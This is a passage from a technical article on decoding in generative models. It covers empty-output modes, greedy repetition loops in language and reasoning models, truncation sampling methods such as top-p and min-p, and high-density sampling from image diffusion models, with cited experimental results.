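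The probability of an empty translation fell as the source sentence got longer, but the mode was empty more often because the probability of any particular good translation fell much faster. In Shi and colleagues' German-to-English results without label smoothing, each token of the human translation added an average of about −0.40 to its log-probability, while the empty translation's log-probability averaged about −8.94. If these averages held at every length, a human translation would become less probable than the empty one at around 22 tokens. At 40 tokens, its log-probability would be −16, making it over a thousand times less probable than the empty translation.

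However, those figures come from a model whose training data contained no empty translations, so the relation with length supports only part of the contamination argument. It shows that a single bad text can become more probable than any good one as the number of good ones grows, but the bad text's probability may come from noise in the data or from model error.

The cause probably differs from model to model. *Making the Most of your Model* discusses empty sequences in Europarl, a collection of translated proceedings of the European Parliament, so contamination could explain the empty outputs of translation models. For the story model, Yoshida and colleagues attribute the empty endings to model error. The stories were much cleaner than translation data, yet the model gave an empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000. They suspect that fine-tuning hadn't fully replaced what GPT-2 had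 learned earlier about when to end a text.

Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, raises a broader objection. The contamination argument assumes that a model sees many answers to each input, but a training set usually has just one, and a new input has none. The model therefore has to generalise from contexts that look similar. For example, it might treat "He painted the old" and "He repaired the old" alike and predict the next word from the words that followed either phrase. Some of these predictions will fit badly. Over a whole text, they spread the probability across many more outputs, which makes it easier for a small amount of noise to become the mode. Eikema offers this as a hypothesis and leaves the experiments to others.

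Eikema also considers a suggestion by Meister and colleagues that human text tends to have a surprisal near the entropy, so a good model's most probable text, its mode, would often look unlike human writing. Eikema sees too little evidence that this must be true of language models, and cites the good modes in grammar correction as proof that models can have better ones.

### When a perfect model has a bad mode

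Even if model error explains many of the measured cases, eliminating it wouldn't guarantee a good mode, because a model that perfectly matches contaminated training data also matches the mistakes in it. An empty mode is therefore not enough to show that a model is bad without knowing how probable the model makes the empty text and how often it occurred in the data.

Cleaning the data would not reliably solve the problem for long texts either. If there are 2^100 about equally likely good answers, a mistake that appears in identical form once in a trillion examples is still far more probable than any one of them. Removing every empty text would fix that defect, but a copied prompt or a stock phrase could become the mode instead.

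Fine-tuning changes the distribution and seems to help, as the lower rates for Alpaca and Guanaco suggest. Another option is to leave the model alone and search for the most probable text that has a certain property, such as being complete and relevant:

$$x^{*}_{a}=\arg\max_x P(x\mid A(x)=a)$$

Here A(x) is the property of the text and a is its desired value. Fixing the length is the simplest case. For properties that are harder to define, Yoshida and colleagues used their classifier-guided beam search.

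This kind of search can find texts that are both better and more probable. In one story, a student who had struggled with math was about to start college. Ordinary beam search, forced to stop after five tokens, produced the unfinished "She was so excited", with a log-probability of −14.33. The length-aware search found "Kelly got accepted." at −10.09, which is about 70 times as probable.

They also tried the method on LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning it. To train the classifier, they labelled outputs as good or bad with a reward model, which scores the quality of answers. On 248 instructions, human raters preferred the guided search's output 55% of the time and the ordinary beam search's output 30.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. Even where ordinary beam search produced some text, the reward model gave the guided output a higher score 59.9% of the time and a lower one 19% of the time.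 But because the reward model scores overall quality, the classifier did more than screen out defects, and the experiment doesn't show how good the answers would have been with screening alone.

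## Why does always choosing probable words lead to repetition?

In open-ended tasks, greedy decoding and beam search with a small beam tend to repeat the same phrase over and over. These methods seldom return the empty texts that exact search finds. Holtzman and colleagues measured how often the repetition occurs by having GPT-2 continue 5,000 openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

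| Text | Ends in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, beam of 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.3 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.7 |

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits. A perplexity of 12.4 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among about 12 equally probable tokens. Text from wider beams loops less by this measure, but largely because it is shorter.

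Word probabilities also vary far more in human-written text than in beam search text, where nearly every word is predictable. People rarely write several highly predictable words in a row without a surprising one. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a property of human language, because people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models with the same training objective would therefore not solve the repetition problem. Later chat models looped much less, but the problem returned in models that write long chains of reasoning.

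### How a loop starts and why it continues

Greedy decoding always makes the same choice in the same situation. For example, suppose a very simple model looks only at the last word. After "the", its most probable next word is "end" (10%), after "end" it is "of" (60%), and after "of" it is "the" (40%). Starting from "the", greedy decoding will repeat "the end of" forever. Sampling completes this loop once with a probability of only 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4%, so it almost always leaves the loop before getting back to "the".

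Repeating a phrase usually makes a real language model assign it a higher probability, even though the model takes the whole text into account and could in principle assign it a lower one. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase such as "I don't know" made the next one more probable. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly sampled ones.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, found the same effect in eleven newer open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated sentences up to 200 times and recorded the probability of each token that continued the repetition. By the end, the typical repeated token was between about 400 times (Llama 3.2 3B) and 66 million times (Gemma 2 9B) as probable as all other tokens combined, depending on the model.

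Greedy decoding can't leave a loop if the loop's next token is the most probable one at every position. Sampling can always leave, but it may take a long time. If a loop has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 99%, the whole loop repeats 82% of the time and lasts for an average of 4.5 more rounds. At 99.99% per token, the average is about 500 more rounds, or 10,000 tokens.

Researchers disagree about how much of this repetition comes from the training data. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by how repetitive they were. More repetitive training texts led to more repetitive outputs, and making the model ignore repeated words during training reduced repetition. Unlikelihood training, another early remedy, penalises repeated text.

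The data can't be the whole explanation, though. Vera Zúñiga compared models trained on the same collection of text by always choosing the most probable next token given only the last two tokens. Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token forever from 43% of random starting points, while the similarly sized GPT-Neo-125M did so from 5%. The test is very artificial, and the results change when the models have a longer context.

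### A greedy loop need not be the mode

A greedy loop may be very improbable as a whole, even though each of its tokens is the most probable one at its position. A 200-token text with a perplexity of 1.50 has a probability of about 1 in 10^35. A human text of the same length with a perplexity of 12.4 is far less probable, at about 1 in 10^219. But an empty continuation is more probable than the loop if the end marker has a probability above 1 in 10^35 at the start. This fits the earlier observation that GPT-2 stopped right after the opening when the beam was wide enough.

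*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) showed that greedy decoding can produce an endless loop even when that loop has a probability of exactly zero. Suppose that the end marker always has a probability of at least 1%. The chance that a sample goes on for more than 1,000 tokens is then at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and it approaches zero as the length grows. But greedy decoding never picks the end marker if another token is always more probable. For their proof, Welleck and colleagues constructed a network that always ranks the end marker last. Beam search never ends its output on this network either.

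### Loops in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine such models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. At each of six temperatures (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), they generated 20 responses per problem, each limited to about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. They chose this strict criterion because solutions often reuse an expression for good reasons.

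All nine models looped at low temperatures, and the loops became rarer as the temperature rose. Six of the models were from two families:

| Model | Responses that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

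The OpenThinker3 models were trained by distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from texts generated by a larger "teacher". The smallest student looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

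Harder problems also caused more loops. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the 20 easiest. Microsoft's two Phi-4 models were an exception. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text". This happened more on easy problems because the models solved those more often.

The relation with size is less clear in *Circular Reasoning* by Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), who wrote 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. The distilled Qwen models again looped less as they got larger, from 62% of cases at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. But Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all looped in 27% to 31% of cases, and one distilled model with 8 billion looped in only 15%. Many of these loops were runs of digits,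 which also occurred in models without reasoning training, while loops of whole sentences occurred mostly in reasoning models.

Duan and colleagues also found that the meaning of the text starts to repeat before the wording does. A detector that monitored the models' internal states caught 64% to 76% of sentence loops an average of 36 to 51 sentences before the wording repeated, but it raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal texts.

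### A hard step next to an easy one

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which learning errors lead to loops. One arises when the correct step is harder to learn than an alternative. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates the problem the other 30%. Restating the problem is easy to learn. The correct step depends on details that the student hasn't learned to use, so the student can't pick it out from n equally likely steps.

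Let p be the probability that the teacher goes back. The student has to choose a probability q₀ for going back and q₁ to qₙ for the possible next steps. Training minimises the average surprisal of the teacher's choices:

$$-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the minimum is where each one matches how often the student sees that action:

$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

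For p = 0.3 and n = 5, going back keeps its probability of 0.3, but each of the five forward steps gets 0.7/5 = 0.14. The total probability of moving forward is still 0.7, as in the teacher. But greedy decoding compares single actions, so it goes back, reaches the same choice and goes back again. Three indistinguishable steps are enough to cause this, because 0.7/3 is less than 0.3.

They tested this on an artificial task in which a network walks from a starting point to a hub and then chooses one of five paths, only one of which leads to the goal. The walks in the training data moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the trained network often went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the paths were short enough for the network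 to learn which one was right, the loops almost disappeared.

Something similar seems to happen in real solutions. In one AIME problem about sorting letters into pairs, OpenThinker3 1.5B kept restating that the letters in each pair are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations from OpenThinker3 and 50 from its teacher, all at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, as the judge, found an important new idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of OpenThinker3's.

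In the walking task, a loop can also reinforce itself when the training data contains very little repetition. When one training walk in 1,000 went back and forth endlessly, the network's probability of going back rose toward 1 as a loop continued. This is roughly what a good predictor should do. The probability that an ordinary walk returns from the hub eight times in a row is at most 0.3^8, or about 1 in 15,000. So after eight returns, the walk is at least 15 times as likely to be one of the endless ones as an ordinary one.

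### The same mistake again and again

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walks took one of the five paths at random and returned to the start whenever they reached a wrong end. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were off by up to about 0.05, and these small errors mattered because they tended to persist. The most probable path stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the hub, so always choosing it would often repeat the previous choice.

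Greedy decoding turns this slight preference into a fixed choice. The network took its most visited path an average of 12 times per walk and reached the goal only 44% of the time. Its repeated choices only partly explain its consistency, because its second most probable path, which greedy decoding never picks, also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. When the training walks were slightly more likely to take new paths, the network never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

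OpenThinker3 1.5B behaved similarly on a problem about numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, identified a contradiction and started over, then repeated the mistake several more times.

### What a higher temperature does and doesn't fix

Raising the temperature makes the model more likely to leave a loop, but it can't tell the model which step is right. In the example with five indistinguishable steps, the student's probabilities change as follows:

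| | Going back | The correct step | Each of the four wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Student, greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Student, T = 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Student, T = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Student, T = 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Student, T = 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The correct step never becomes more probable than a wrong one, and its probability can't rise above 1/6 at any temperature, so the student needs many more attempts than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues tested this with training walks that explored some wrong paths. At temperature 1, the network's walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's, and it reached the goal 72% of the time within a length limit that was almost always enough for the teacher. Temperature worked much better against the small persistent errors, where accuracy rose to about 99% and the walks were about as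 long as the teacher's.

The temperature needed to escape a loop varies. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that GPT-2's median probability of staying in a loop until the end of a 320-token text fell from 89% at a temperature of 0.31 to 6% at 0.75. But Chen and Wang found that Qwen3-4B still looped up to the 3,000-token limit in 24 of 360 responses to prompts for structured texts such as tables and lists. They sampled at temperature 1 without truncating the distribution, so loops made up about 7% of the model's own distribution on these prompts.

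Developers of open-weight reasoning models generally advise against greedy decoding. The 2025 documentation for Qwen3, in a copy posted by vc3vc3, warns in capital letters not to use greedy decoding because it can cause "endless repetitions". It recommends a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning. Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 27B* page, which covers a newer model, lists recommended temperatures of 1 for reasoning and 0.7 for direct answers.

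Some settings also include a presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared. PhilippeEiffel, in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, quotes a recommended penalty of 1.5 for Qwen3.6 on reasoning tasks without a chain of thought. This divides a repeated token's probability relative to a new one by about 4.5. That may be enough to prevent a loop from forming, but not to end one whose next token is already hundreds or millions of times as probable as everything else.

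## How much does cutting off improbable words help?

Drawing every token at random from a model's own probabilities avoids most loops, but it sometimes produces tokens that make no sense. Suppose that at some point in a text, 50,000 tokens would make no sense, and the model gives each a probability of 1 in 5 million. Any particular one will almost certainly not be drawn, but together they have a probability of 1%. If this is true at every step, a 200-token text has an 87% chance of containing at least one token that makes no sense.

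Holtzman and colleagues call these tokens the "unreliable tail" of the distribution. A bad token also makes later predictions worse, because it becomes part of the context and the model then has to continue a text unlike those it learned from. Holtzman and colleagues think this is why plain samples from GPT-2 were harder to predict than human writing.

Training does little to remove the tail. It heavily penalises a model for giving a real next word far too little probability, but putting 1% of the probability on nonsense adds only about 0.015 bits to the average surprisal per token. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) say in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* that models learn to give good texts a high probability without learning that every text with a high probability must be good.

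Truncation discards the least probable tokens before each draw. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved that discarding all tokens below some probability can guarantee that every remaining token is a possible continuation. For example, if a model never overestimates a probability by more than 0.1 percentage points, any token it gives more than 0.1% must be possible. But the cut also removes rare words that would have been fine.

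### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as "nucleus sampling", keeps tokens in order from the most probable until their total probability reaches p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. All three then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

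Suppose the text so far is "She opened the drawer and took out a" and the vocabulary has eight tokens:

| Next token | Model | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, fraction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pen | 40% | 50.6% | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| letter | 24% | 30.4% | 26.4% | 25.0% |
| knife | 15% | 19.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% |
| photo | 12% | 0 | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| sandwich | 5% | 0 | 0 | 5.2% |
| river | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
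| of | 1.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| seven | 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For top-p, the running total is 40%, 64%, 79% and then 91%, so the cutoff comes after "photo". For min-p, the threshold is 4%, a tenth of 40%, so it keeps "sandwich" and removes "river".

Holtzman and colleagues object to top-k because no fixed number suits every context. After "The United States of", the word "America" might have a probability of 97%. Top-k with k = 3 would still keep two other tokens and make them slightly more probable, whereas top-p and min-p would keep only "America". In another context, 100 nouns might fit equally well, each with a probability of 0.95%. Top-k would discard 97 of them, top-p five and min-p none.

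### What temperature does

Temperature changes which outputs are typical. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.75, a temperature of 1/2 squares both probabilities and rescales them:

$$\frac{0.75^2}{0.75^2+0.25^2}=\frac{0.5625}{0.625}=0.9$$

The result is another biased coin, with its own typical set. In 1,000 tosses, the number of heads is now usually within about 9 of 900, instead of within 14 of 750. The entropy falls from 0.811 to 0.469 bits per toss, so the typical set shrinks from about 2^811 sequences to about 2^469. A sequence with 900 heads is much too probable to be typical of the original coin, but it isn't the mode either. The mode, all heads, is now far more probable, at about 10^-46 instead of 10^-125, but in practice it still never turns up. The temperature would have to fall to about 0.15 before half of the samples were all heads, and even lower for longer sequences.

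Truncation either removes tails entirely or has no effect on the coin. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps both sides, because the probability of heads is less than 90%. With p = 0.7, it keeps only heads, so every sample is the mode.

Temperature has a much stronger effect on a long tail. Suppose the eight words in the drawer example share 99% of the probability, and 50,000 nonsense tokens share the other 1% equally.

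| Temperature | Total probability of the nonsense tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 1.3 | 20% |
| 2 | 90% |

At a temperature of 0.7, truncation has almost nothing left to remove. At a temperature of 2, top-p with p = 0.9 no longer works, because it keeps about 44,000 nonsense tokens to reach 90% of the probability. Min-p still removes all the nonsense tokens, since each is about 1,400 times less probable than "pen", but it now keeps all eight words, even "seven". These results assume that the temperature is applied before the cut. If the cut comes first, the temperature doesn't affect which tokens each method keeps.

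### The likelihood trap

Cutting off improbable words makes texts more probable, which also improves them up to a point. To find that point, Zhang and colleagues gave a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters the first 20 words of existing texts and had it write 30 more tokens. They picked 100 continuations with a wide range of probabilities, and 146 online raters judged them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

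The ratings rose with the log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern the "likelihood trap". If this is a natural logarithm, the turning point corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 14% per token. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons' start to the 2015 football season, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 was sensible sports news, while one at −14 soon began to repeat the prompt word for word.

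The turning point is a rough estimate from 100 short texts by one old model, and it probably differs between prompts. For one prompt, fewer than 0.5% of plain samples were more probable than the turning point, but for some others nearly half were.

Zhang and colleagues also compared temperature, top-k and top-p, using 48 prompts and nearly 10,000 samples. Plain sampling produced the most varied outputs and got the lowest ratings of the standard methods. A low temperature gives better ratings than a high value of p, so they compared the methods at settings that produced equal entropy. The methods were about equally good over a wide range of entropies. Top-p did better than top-k, and top-k better than temperature, only when the outputs had little variety.

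They also found that the probability of the whole text isn't all that matters. When they paired samples at a temperature of 0.7 with plain samples of the same total probability, raters preferred the low-temperature ones. A plain sample can reach the same total with several very predictable words and one absurd one. (Their own method, which favoured probable whole texts and excluded those past the turning point, did worse than the standard methods.)

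### Is good text about as surprising as average?

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, offer an explanation for the trap. People use language to convey information, and a text with too little surprisal is boring while one with too much is hard to follow. Their "expected information hypothesis" is that human-like text usually has a surprisal within some distance ε of the entropy H of natural language:

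$$H-\varepsilon\ \le\ -\log P(x)\ \le\ H+\varepsilon$$

They tested this with stories from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and news summaries from another model, BART. Raters scored over 3,000 texts. For each prompt, the researchers estimated the model's entropy from 100 plain samples, then counted how often the surprisal of the human text and the three best-rated model texts fell within one standard deviation of that estimate. These texts fell within the range more often than plain samples did, by more than chance would explain. Texts inside the range also had higher average ratings than those outside it, and the worst texts tended to have too little surprisal.

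This is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it may seem. Models learn from human text, so new human text should be about as probable under a well-trained model as the model's own samples, regardless of why people write the way they do. Also, four of the eight decoding methods searched for probable text, which helps explain why so many of the bad texts were too predictable.

Most plain samples also have a surprisal near the entropy, so Meister and colleagues propose in *Locally Typical Sampling* the stricter condition that each token's surprisal should be close to the entropy of the next-token distribution at that point. Their method ranks the tokens by how far their surprisal is from this entropy and keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a threshold τ.

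In the eight-word drawer example, the entropy is 2.26 bits. The surprisals of "letter" (2.06 bits) and "knife" (2.74) are closest to it, followed by "photo" (3.06) and "pen" (1.32). With τ = 0.3, the method keeps only "letter" and "knife". Unlike the other methods, it can discard the most probable token, which here is "pen". With τ = 0.9, it keeps the same four words as top-p.

Raters scored 200 texts per method from 1 to 5. Repetition here means how often a token had already appeared shortly before.

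| Method | Stories, rating | Stories, repetition | Summaries, rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 4.12 | 0.28 | 4.31 |
| Beam search, beam of 5 | not tested | not tested | 4.35 |
| Plain sampling | 4.13 | 0.26 | 4.29 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 0.35 | 4.31 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.30 | 4.26 |
| Locally typical, best τ for each task | 4.15 | 0.30 | 4.32 |

The standard errors are 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries, so most of these differences could be due to chance, and the ratings give little reason to prefer locally typical sampling. It did produce less repetition than top-k, and the amount of repetition depended less on the chosen setting than it did with top-k or top-p.

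The summarization results are also a problem for the hypothesis. Beam search had the highest rating, although its summaries had a perplexity of only 1.39 under the model, compared with 10.29 for the human summaries. Readers may not mind a predictable summary as long as it covers the article.

### The dispute over min-p

Min-p became popular after *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) claimed that it improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. The evidence included human ratings, tests with math and science questions, and creative writing judged by another language model. The paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference.

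Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the same evidence and concluded that it doesn't support the claim. The original paper left out the human study's ratings for plain sampling, which made up a third of all its scores. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of the twelve comparisons, but after they corrected for the number of tests, it was significantly better only in quality against plain sampling at a temperature of 3.

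The original researchers responded with a new human study, in which min-p did better than the other methods under some conditions. But every method scored higher under other conditions, for example at a temperature of 1 instead of 2, so someone who wanted the best text would have chosen those instead.

For the tests with right answers, Schaeffer and colleagues were concerned about unequal tuning. The best of 20 settings will usually look better than the best of two, even if the methods are equally good. They ran nine models, each before and after chat training, on school math problems at 31 temperatures, and compared each method's best score after trying the same number of settings for each. Min-p had no consistent advantage. With a different prompt format, it scored higher for two of twelve models. In a blog post about this work, Schaeffer describes a PhD student who spent three months trying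 to improve on min-p and came to feel that any method could be made to win by presenting results selectively.

Min-p does help when the temperature is very high. In *p-less Sampling* (2025), Llama 3 70B solved about 93% of the same kind of math problems with either top-p or min-p at the lowest temperature. At the highest, it solved 62% with top-p and 92% with min-p, as the calculation with 50,000 nonsense tokens would predict. But both methods did about as well at the lowest temperature, so there was no reason to raise the temperature for these problems.

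### Do these settings still matter?

Cutting off improbable words seems to matter little for questions with definite answers at ordinary temperatures. Most systems have default temperatures between 0.6 and 1. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on school math problems and harder multiple-choice questions.

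Six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because more of their texts ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. This is what one would expect if bad tokens had derailed the texts. In a small sample of texts from Llama 3.1 8B that hit the limit, those at 1.3 were all degenerate, and those at 0.7 were all coherent but unfinished.

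In La Rosa's tests, truncation recovered most of the accuracy lost at a temperature of 1.3. The best method for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. But for the six models that stayed accurate at temperatures of 0.7 and 1, no truncation method gained more than 3.3 points over plain sampling at those temperatures, and even that could be chance. With only 50 questions per task, the study can't rule out gains of up to 9 points. Llama 3.1 8B, however, had already lost accuracy at a temperature of 1, and min-p raised its accuracy there by about 11 points.

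Further training of the base model also makes a difference. Hermes 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model but were trained differently afterward, and Hermes lost half as much accuracy as Llama. The study doesn't show which part of the training helped, and it didn't cover reasoning modes or open-ended writing.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested stories from the OLMo models at temperatures from 0.2 to 1 and top-p values from 0.85 to 1. Top-p had no consistent effect on how similar the stories were. Temperature mattered appreciably only for the version that had been trained on example answers but not yet on people's preferences. Its self-similarity score fell from 99.2 to 76.9 as the temperature rose. A likely reason is that later training leaves so little uncertainty about the next token that changing either setting has little effect.

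This may not apply to every use. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which uses language models to simulate people's decisions, reports that sampling settings can substantially change how spread out and how extreme the simulated responses are. The variety of responses is the result of interest there, so cutting off improbable words can make the simulation wrong even if the average answer stays the same.

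## What do the most probable images look like?

Steering image models toward high density has produced blank pictures, cartoon-like drawings and blurred photographs. Researchers already knew that a high likelihood doesn't guarantee a good picture. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) credits a 2016 paper by Theis, van den Oord and Bethge with showing that a model can give real images a high likelihood and still produce bad samples, or give them a low likelihood and produce good ones.

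One reason is that an image's surprisal is so large that a big change in the quality of a model's samples hardly affects it. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, each stored as 3,072 numbers. A good model gives a new photograph a surprisal of about 10,600 bits. Suppose a second model draws 1% of its samples from the good model and produces noise for the other 99%. It gives every photograph at least a hundredth of the density that the good model does, so the surprisal rises by at most 6.6 bits. Conversely, a model that had only memorised its training photographs would produce perfect pictures but give new photographs almost no likelihood.

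### Higher likelihood for foreign images

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs. Glow turns an image into Gaussian noise through reversible steps, so one can compute the image's exact density. The trained model gave new photographs of the same kind an average surprisal of 3.46 bits per stored number, but only 2.39 to pictures of house numbers, a kind of image absent from its training data. Over a whole picture, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the density of a house-number picture is about 10^994 times that of a photograph like those in CIFAR-10.

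The model still doesn't generate house numbers because they take up very little volume, like the region around the centre of a Gaussian. If fewer than one sample in a million is a house number, house numbers must take up less than about 1/10^1,000 of the volume that photographs do.

The same thing happened with two other types of model, and with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. But the effect occurs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs.

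Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much the pixels vary. House-number pictures have roughly the same average colours as the photographs, but their pixel values have 11% to 21% lower variance, depending on the colour channel. They therefore lie closer to the centre of the distribution, where the density is higher. Moving all of a picture's pixels toward mid-grey also raised its likelihood. Pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihood, with a surprisal of 0.59 bits per number.

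### How to sample at high density

Karczewski and colleagues went further than comparing existing pictures and changed a diffusion model's sampling procedure so that it would produce high-density images. In ordinary random sampling, each small step from noise to image follows the rule

$$dx=\bigl(f(t)\,x-g(t)^2\,\nabla\log p_t(x)\bigr)\,dt+g(t)\,dW$$

The functions f and g are fixed in advance and depend only on the time t, which runs backwards from pure noise to the finished image. The term ∇log p_t(x) is the score, the direction in which the density rises fastest. Because time runs backwards, dt is negative, so the score term moves the image toward higher density despite its minus sign. The last term, dW, adds a little fresh noise.

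The high-density sampler follows this rule until a chosen time, when the image is only partly denoised. From then on, it leaves out the last term, the fresh noise, but keeps the pull at full strength, so nothing counteracts it. Many image generators already work without fresh noise, but they halve the pull to compensate, so their images are still spread out like the training data.

Suppose an image is a single number drawn from a standard bell curve, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 has turned it into 2. Given this result, the possible original numbers follow a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Ordinary random sampling draws from that curve, while the high-density sampler always returns its mode, 1.

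The result is the exact mode only if the data is Gaussian. In general, the equation for the path to the mode has another term, which contains third derivatives of the log-density. The log-density of a Gaussian is quadratic, so its third derivatives are zero and so is the term. Images aren't Gaussian, but including the term would make each step take at least 6,000 times as much computation for CIFAR-10, and about 400,000 times as much for 256×256 images. A smooth path to the mode also may not exist. In an example with three peaks on a line, the mode jumped from one peak to another as the noise decreased.

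The sampler therefore produces images of very high density, but they aren't guaranteed to be modes. Even the exact version would find only the most probable clean image for a particular noisy one, and other noisy images could lead to clean images of higher density.

### Blank, cartoon-like and blurred pictures

On CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues generated a high-density image and 512 ordinary samples from the same partly denoised image. The high-density image was more probable than all 512 samples at every noise level they tested. They also compared average surprisals in five models, two of them trained on CIFAR-10. The table includes the CIFAR-10 model tuned for sample quality but not the one trained purely for likelihood. For each model, it shows the high-density setting with the lowest average surprisal.

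| Training images | Ordinary samples, bits per number | High-density samples, bits per number | Ratio of densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4.23 | 0.46 | about 10^3,500 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels wide | 3.16 | −2.74 | about 10^22,000 |
| Faces, 256 pixels wide | 1.01 | −4.01 | about 10^297,000 |
| Churches, 256 pixels wide | 0.77 | −1.15 | about 10^114,000 |

(A surprisal can be negative here because a density can be greater than 1.)

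The images' appearance depended on when the sampler dropped the noise term. Dropping it early, while the image was still mostly noise, tended to produce a blank image. Dropping it midway produced a cartoon with flat areas of colour and clear outlines, although the training data contained no cartoons. Dropping it near the end produced a blurred photograph. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, also produced cartoon-like and blurred pictures, even though every prompt began with "A photo of".

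A likely reason is that a diffusion model settles the overall layout before the details. Early on, when nothing is settled, the image with the highest probability density is an empty one. Halfway through, the noisy image already determines the main shapes and colours but not the textures, and the densest completion leaves the surfaces flat. Near the end, only the finest details are undecided, and leaving them out blurs the picture.

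Some of this may be network error, because the networks learn the score from noisy versions of real images and may be wrong about images unlike those. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) note in *Devil is in the Details* that the predictions are only accurate for noisy images of ordinary density. The high-density sampler is designed to leave that region.

### Blurring and file size

Karczewski and colleagues blurred pictures of faces by six different amounts, which tests the connection between smoothness and density without the unusual sampler. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and more blur raised it further.

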